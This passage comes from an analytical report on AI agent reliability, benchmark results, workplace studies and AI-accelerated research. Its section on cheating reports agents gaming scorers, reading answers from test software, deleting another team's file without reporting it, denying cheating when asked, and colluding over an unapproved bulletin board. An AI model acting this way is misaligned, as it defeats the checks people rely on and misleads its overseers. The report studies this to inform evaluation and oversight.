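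Zhao also tested an assumption behind all these calculations, that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. In four experiments, Zhao gave two openly available reasoning models a short and a long version of the same problem and compared accuracy only on the steps both versions shared. Doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the shared steps in all four experiments, largely because the longer version came with longer lists of data. Splitting a long job into short ones, where possible, may therefore recover some accuracy.

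### Once in *k* tries, or every time

The training experiments used pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which is *p*ᵏ if each succeeds independently with probability *p*. An agent with a 90% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed in all five only 59% of the time.

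Proof search and hunting for security flaws need only the first kind of success. An agent that issues refunds overnight needs the second kind, with *k* equal to the number of customers. If it handles a thousand refunds a night and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it makes no mistakes on only 37% of nights. A programmer who reads an agent's code before using it is somewhere in between, because a programmer who spots a failure loses only the time it takes to read the code and try again.

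The two measures also distinguish between agents with the same average. Both of these score 60%:

| | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds at 60% of tasks, never at the others | 60% | 60% |
| Succeeds 60% of the time at every task | 99% | 8% |

On METR's tasks, real agents are closer to the first row than independent attempts would be. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites another analysis in which the horizon for four successes out of four was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Under Ord's formula, it would be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard.

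This pattern makes a second attempt less valuable, because an agent that failed a task once will probably fail it again.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and devised twelve measures for them. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

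Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked the agent how confident it was.

| Dimension | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar outcomes, actions and costs over repeated runs | Outcomes still vary a good deal, even in the newest models |
| Robustness | Performance when tools fail, or when formats or wording change | Good with failures and formats, uneven with rewording |
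| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | Confidence more accurate on average, but mixed at picking out failures |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how badly | Far fewer violations in the newest models; wrong charges and refunds most common |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average would hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

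The result on predictability matters most for anyone deciding what to check. An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from those reports which tasks failed. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated than older ones. They also got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

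The overall score needs careful reading, though, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. For consistency of outcomes, they average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task. An agent with a 10% success rate on every task scores 0.64, and so does one with a 90% success rate. But the first has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding five times in a row, while the second has a 59% chance. The consistency score can therefore stay flat while an agent becomes far more useful to an employer. The overall score also counts different routes to the same correct result as inconsistency, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers.

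Even so, the study is good evidence that accuracy and dependability can improve at different speeds. It compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would be more consistent under the same conditions. It also includes none of the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

### How often agents cheat

One part of reliability is whether an agent does a job by acceptable means. A newer project, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of 20 models for reward hacking, a form of cheating. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage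 deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty makes the order near the top unclear. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the uncertainty can't account for the difference between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

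An agent that rarely cheats in any one run can still be likely to cheat at least once over many runs. At a rate of 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one instance in 100 independent runs is 55%, and at 4.1% it is over 98%. These scenarios were designed to measure cheating, so the rate in routine office work may well be lower.

Rates vary widely between models from the same company, which suggests that training matters a great deal. Google's rates run from 8.0% to 62.8%, and the rate for Anthropic's Opus line fell from 14.1% to 4.1% in one update. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports this. It found attempted cheating in every model it examined on cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Greater capability by itself doesn't seem to stop cheating or make it more frequent, but it could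 make each instance harder to detect.

### Checking, repeating and voting

Engineers often build dependable systems from undependable parts, and the obvious response to these failure rates is to do the same with AI. Copies of an AI system are cheap, so a company can run several, compare their answers and check the work before using it.

Voting among copies works well when their errors are independent. If each copy is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of three is right 97% of the time and the majority of five 99%. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, voting among three lowers accuracy to 35%.

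Shared errors limit how much a majority vote among copies can help. Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time, but all copies misread the same 5% of questions in the same way. Even if their other errors are independent, the majority of a thousand copies can't be right more than 95% of the time. METR's repeated runs suggest that shared failures are common, at least among runs of a single model. Using different models should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because the trick that beat KataGo also beat Go programs that other teams had trained separately.

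A checker can do much better than a vote, because it can pick out a correct answer that most copies missed. Suppose an agent keeps trying until a checker accepts its answer. If the checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, the accepted answer is correct with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*):

| Success per attempt | *f* = 0 | *f* = 1% | *f* = 10% | *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
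| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 95% |

The first row shows why the method that suits proof search is hard to use elsewhere. With a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers, half of the accepted answers would be wrong. The bottom row is more encouraging for ordinary work, where a mediocre checker is enough if the agent is already good.

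Checking each step is especially effective. If a checker catches nine out of ten errors in the twenty-step job and sends those steps back for another try, each accepted step is right about 99.5% of the time instead of 95%, and the whole job succeeds 90% of the time instead of 36%. This works only if the agent can repeat the step. It can rewrite a paragraph, but it can't take back an email or restore a deleted file that has no backup.

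The calculation also assumes that the checker's mistakes are random, and cheating breaks that assumption. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that they could pass by finding a hidden string of text. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the testing software. More attempts against such a checker would produce more passes by cheating as well as more legitimate ones. Strict instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them.

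Asking an agent about its own work is a poor substitute for an outside check. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Outside checks help least on judgment tasks, where accurate ones are slow or expensive, so a human reviewer may still be needed and would slow the work.

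Several agents working together may not fail independently. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the scorer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents, using 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that knew passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated when they had no earlier work to look at, compared with 94% when they saw that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted.

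Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, as 34% of the agents that saw an AI reviewer turn down a teammate's cheat still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

Sharing work is one of software's main advantages over people, but here it spreads bad methods as readily as good ones. A company can keep its agents apart so that their errors are more independent, but then the agents can't learn from one another. Or it can let them share work but remove anything rejected from the record before other agents see it. How well that works again depends on how much the checker catches.

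## Paid work and workplaces outside AI companies

A client who orders a floor plan needs one that a builder can use, and may have to pay someone else to redraw one that is 90% right. Two large benchmarks test AI agents against this standard on jobs that professionals have already done.

### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They removed work that needs physical labour, takes a long time to judge or is hard to display in a web browser. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 after several rounds of review. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, games and data analysis. The median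 project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed marking scheme for each project, but work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards. The index therefore depends a good deal on judgment, particularly in design.

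| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In 2025, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of AI agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

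Better tools account for some of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July set-up, in which each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar set-ups, with smaller budgets, and completed only 6.3% and 8.3%, so the model probably matters a great deal too. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

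An agent that is cheap per attempt can still be expensive per acceptable result if it usually fails. In July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals, and someone would still have had to identify the acceptable results. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would bring the cost down to about $360 per acceptable result.

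The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems because they rejected nearly everything. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

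People would not necessarily score 100% on the index. The standard is the professional's version, and the freelancers chose which samples of their work to sell. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first. Nobody knows how often, so the index can show rapid progress more clearly than how far AI is from the typical freelancer.

In METR's software tests, AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, but in July the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on freelance projects. Agents failed at some work that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game by playing it, but finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. A time horizon for freelance work as a whole would therefore mean very little.

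### Agents' Last Exam

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) aimed for wider coverage. They grouped computer-based occupations from the US government's official classification into 55 subfields. More than 250 experts helped build the tasks, many of them from projects they had already completed. The full collection has 1,490 tasks, about a tenth of them public.

Programs do nearly all the scoring. In many tasks, the work must meet a condition before it can earn any marks. If an agent writes instructions for a metal-cutting machine, for example, the program first checks whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is zero, however accurate the rest is. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished part would match the intended shape. A few tasks need a language model to judge an image or a video, which it does by answering narrow yes-or-no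 questions.

There are three tiers of difficulty. "Near-Term" contains tasks that agents could already partly do in June 2026, "Full-Spectrum" covers all 55 subfields, and "Last-Exam" contains the hardest tasks. The table shows how often two leading combinations of model and agent software fully completed a task.

| Tier | Tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
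| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 34.3% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 20.9% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks, without duplicates | 152 | 24.0% | 22.0% |

No system completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks, but that tier is meant to hold tasks that most agents fail. The middle row is a better guide to how broad the systems' abilities are.

By the autumn the best scores were much higher. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results on a revised set of 122 tasks, led by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. The tasks have changed since June, so the scores don't show how much of the increase is due to better models. The new list also doesn't give separate scores for each tier.

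Both benchmarks differ from exams, whose questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, have one correct answer and take seconds or minutes. MMLU, a well-known set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, is an exam of this kind. A model can get full marks on its accounting questions without being able to open a company's files, notice that two of them conflict and produce a correct set of accounts. An exam also gives credit for each right answer, whereas one bad mistake can make a finished job useless. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available marks on Agents' Last Exam but fully completed fewer than half the tasks.

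Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They concluded that the agent mostly lacked specialist knowledge of the field. If they are right, developers could remove many of these weaknesses by collecting training material for one profession after another, even if training in one profession did not improve the agent's work in others.

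The two benchmarks also suggest that AI does better when results can be checked, as the narrow view predicts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra completed over 40% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, where the results are checkable, but only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge whether a client would be satisfied. However, the two tests cover different work, and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index may be harder.

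A low score on an office task is weak evidence that AI is worse at office work than at programming, because the people who build a test decide how hard to make it. Snorkel AI also lists the best results on other tests, which range from 16% for building financial models in spreadsheets to 46% for legal work. The best results on the programming tests on the same page cover a similar range, from 17% to 65%.

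Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by holding AI to the standard it expects of its own staff. It gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In an earlier, smaller attempt by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. Hong later tested newer models, which still fell short of Epoch AI's standard.

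### Diagnosing simulated patients

Medicine provides a direct comparison between AI and experts outside software and mathematics. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through the same kind of simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis, whereas a medical exam would give them all the relevant findings at the start.

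| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials for the hard cases, so the AI's advantage there probably wasn't just a better memory for rare diseases. The result for emergency cases matters more for everyday medicine. The lead of 33 percentage points shows that AI can be far ahead of generalist doctors on simulated cases in which it has to decide what to find out next.

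However, a simulated patient doesn't forget symptoms, misunderstand a question or refuse a test. The doctor also can't examine the patient or notice that they look worse than they did an hour ago. The physicians were generalists, and in a hospital many would have asked a specialist about the hardest cases. The model may also have read some of the journal's published cases during training.

Each case also has a known final diagnosis, so the researchers, at least, can check the answers. The study adds evidence from another profession, but little about medical decisions with no agreed answer, such as whether a frail patient should have an operation.

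### Trials with people at work

Most people who use AI at work share tasks with it, and the results can differ from what either would produce alone. The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work with or without GPT-4 (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*).

One group of tasks involved developing and marketing a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The researchers designed another task, which required combining spreadsheet figures with clues from interviews, so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard to the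 consultants, so they had no obvious warning about when to distrust the AI.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the task it got wrong doesn't indicate what models get wrong now. The experiment is still useful because it showed that a person working with an AI can do worse than the person would alone.

In METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

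These developers already knew the code extremely well, so the AI helped them less than it would have helped a newcomer, and they spent time checking and correcting its output. The more lasting lesson is that people can badly misjudge whether AI is saving them time, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a follow-up with newer models. By February 2026, METR thought AI was speeding developers up materially but no longer considered this type of trial reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to risk having to work without it.

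A trial can miss a speedup if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to half an hour each. Using AI for everything would reduce the total from 20 hours to 12.5. If the developer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, researchers will find no speedup.

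Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to interpret. If three agents work in parallel and each takes three hours on a task that takes two hours by hand, each task takes longer, but the developer finishes all three in three hours instead of six. METR planned to change its study design and to try other methods, such as analysing records of what coding agents do.

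The slowdown found in the 2025 trial is no longer good evidence about AI's effect on programmers, and the follow-up's raw results probably understate the later speedup. Neither trial shows how much faster a whole company gets, because other work can become the bottleneck when code is written faster.

### Practice environments and real work

AI models can now speed up programmers and prove famous theorems, but they have changed law, architecture and sales much less. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains this using an idea from robotics called the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulated practice environment and the world it represents.

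Lee (2026) compares walking with hammering in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the skill worked on a real robot without changes. Simulating a floor is easy because it stays still. A hammer moves in the hand, and a small error in the simulated friction can leave the robot with a grip that fails on a real hammer. For tasks like this, companies have to collect data by guiding robots by hand or letting clumsy robots learn on the job, both of which are slow and expensive.

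In Go, programming and formal mathematics, a model can practice under the same rules as the real task. Lee argues that most office work is harder to simulate because it involves other people. A developer can give a model a million practice contracts to draft, but can't easily simulate how a nervous client, an opposing lawyer and a judge will react to each one. Lee therefore doesn't expect massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

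This explanation is better than saying that AI is good at mathematics and bad at everything else, because it predicts where progress should be slow. It is close to the distinction between checkable tasks and judgment tasks, but it also requires practice cases to resemble real ones, since even a perfect grader is of limited use without that resemblance.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, even though no exact simulator exists for a client's taste in animation. This is weaker evidence against Lee than it first appears, because the index leaves out much of what Lee thinks is hardest to practise. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as project management. Each project arrives with a complete brief and ends when the agent hands in its files. An AI could therefore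 score 100% and still be poor at dealing with clients or working in a team.

Language models can also play the clients, patients and customers in a practice environment, as they do in some tests. This may narrow the gap if they imitate people well enough. But if they are more patient or predictable than real people, a model could learn habits that work only on them, like the robot's bad grip.

### What the newest models still miss

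Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship and one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls it "almost" AGI, using a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out most whole jobs and dealing with other people.

In one trial, Mollick asked Fable for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of attention a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public projects before the official call for bids. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of business students, but stopped the trial before the business opened, partly out of concern that it would take customers'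 money and fail to deliver. The trial is evidence that Fable can plan a business, but it did not test whether Fable can run one.

Another trial shows the remaining weakness more clearly. Mollick asked Fable for an enjoyable website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched the course, wrote material on all 35 major works and had other agents check its facts. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless series of pages and tests, and the second was a childish game. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems with great confidence while ignoring what Auden had written about them.

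Fable corrected each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had found none of them itself. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety found that agents on freelance projects overrated their own work and that a separate critic improved the results. In Mollick's trial, though, critics had already checked every word. They seem to have been better at catching false statements than at flagging that the website was dull.

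Mollick admits that it can be hard to tell poor taste from poor instructions, and a human designer might also have misjudged what "fun" meant. The evidence is also limited to one expert's impressions of a few projects. Still, if a model can fix a problem but doesn't detect it, someone who knows what good work looks like has to check the result.

### What employment figures can and cannot show

If AI could do most work better than people, the effect might appear in employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that, since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

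The freelance market shows a smaller change. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% after the release of ChatGPT. A freelancer's education, work history and client ratings became about 8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients now seem to treat freelancers in these categories as more interchangeable.

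Neither figure measures the share of work that AI can do. Most of the period came before agents could complete even 5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Some clients probably used a chatbot for part of a job, or for small jobs, such as a short translation, that they would once have paid someone to do. Others may have cut spending for reasons unrelated to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back at about the same time. Comparing exposed occupations with others removes the effect of causes that affect all of them equally, but not of causes that affect the exposed ones more.

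Falling prices can also create work. Suppose AI halves the time needed for an illustration. If customers then order twice as many, illustrators keep all their hours, but if orders rise by only half, a quarter of the hours disappear, even though the AI is equally capable in both cases. New kinds of work may also appear. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, though both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

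Steady employment is just as hard to interpret. If the law requires a doctor to sign off on every diagnosis, a hospital may keep all its doctors even after AI has become better at diagnosis than they are. Companies also take time to change their contracts, insurance and habits, and some customers will pay extra to deal with a person. Lee notes that coding agents have transformed programming but haven't caused the mass unemployment many people expected, so the lack of mass unemployment among lawyers or architects can't show that AI is far behind them.

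## Records from AI companies: does AI speed up AI research?

AI companies' records are the most direct test of the cumulative view, because AI agents there work on the code, experiments and training methods behind the next model. If gains in skill build on one another anywhere, they should do so in these companies. An architect's agent, by contrast, produces floor plans, which do nothing to improve the agent.

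### The links in the loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links:

1. **Capability to labour.** A better model does more research work, or better work.
2. **Labour to effort.** The extra work adds to total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. **Effort to capability.** The extra effort produces a better model.

Davidson asks whether this loop would speed up over time if computing power stayed fixed. A company that buys more chips every year also makes progress because of those chips, so faster progress alone doesn't show that the loop would speed up without the extra chips.

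Progress accelerates only if each doubling of a company's total research effort to date improves capability enough to more than double its effective research input per month. Suppose each doubling of total effort multiplies that monthly input by 2ʳ. If *r* is 1, the next doubling requires twice as much research, but the company does it twice as fast, so it takes as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

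All three links contribute to *r*. Take a company where doubling total effort improves the model enough to quadruple research labour, which is two doublings. If each doubling of labour adds 0.6 doublings of effort, because experiments still have to share the same chips, *r* is 2 × 0.6, or 1.2. If the shortage of chips is worse and each doubling of labour adds only 0.35, *r* is 0.7. Let the first doubling take a year in both cases:

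| Doubling of total effort | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 7.9 months | 22.4 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 27.6 months |
| All five | 46 months | 95 months |

The models and the researchers could be equally good in both columns. Only the shortage of chips differs.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the real loop is far below the threshold. In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to *r*, then *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and each doubling would take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the last. His reasons include diminishing returns and the exponentially growing resources that AI companies need to keep up their pace.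 He also conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. Much better data came out in the following two months.

### What OpenAI's agents finish

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

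On 18 November OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The new figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Both figures measure input, so they rise even when an agent works all night on an unworkable idea.

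Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed a delegated task with no human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each task as a success or a failure where it could find out what happened, and left out the uncertain cases. The November report used an updated version of the method. The tasks with a known outcome are probably easier to check than the rest, because a repaired program shows up clearly in the company's records, while a mediocre research idea may be dropped without a record. AI graders can also be too generous, as the Center for AI Safety found on freelance projects.

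OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of debugging tasks and 10% of design tasks. If debugging makes up a quarter of their tasks, their average success rate is about 23%. If researchers learn what agents do well and raise that share to 72%, the average doubles to 46% even though the agents haven't improved. The bias can also run the other way, because people tend to delegate harder work as they come to trust a tool. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. The observed doubling is therefore reasonable but imprecise evidence of improvement.

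Agents' performance is very uneven even within this one occupation. From 1 August to 18 October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code for serving models to users. The division between checkable tasks and judgment tasks doesn't explain this gap well, since engineers can test serving code. Perhaps the code's worst faults appear only under heavy use, which would make it harder to check than it looks.

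People still make most of the decisions about what to research. OpenAI sorted agents' output from the first eight months of 2026 using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Agents took over a lot of troubleshooting. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Yet more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention.

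Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", or poor work produced in bulk. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last. The interviews cover only a handful of ideas at one company, but they describe the kind of change the cumulative view predicts.

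OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Together, the two answers imply that losing 30% of the chips would hurt as much as losing 40% of the staff.

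Surveys like this deserve little weight, though. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has published several measures of its own. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as before, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output per person, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

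Some measures of single tasks rose much further. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. Research as a whole probably sped up far less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on even a fourfold gain in productivity. It defines a company as having that gain if giving up AI altogether would be an even trade for having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

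METR, which also measures time horizons, examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

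METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the single score that combines many benchmarks:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
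| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The bottom row could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Unreleased models also matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The internal models make that story much harder to maintain. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

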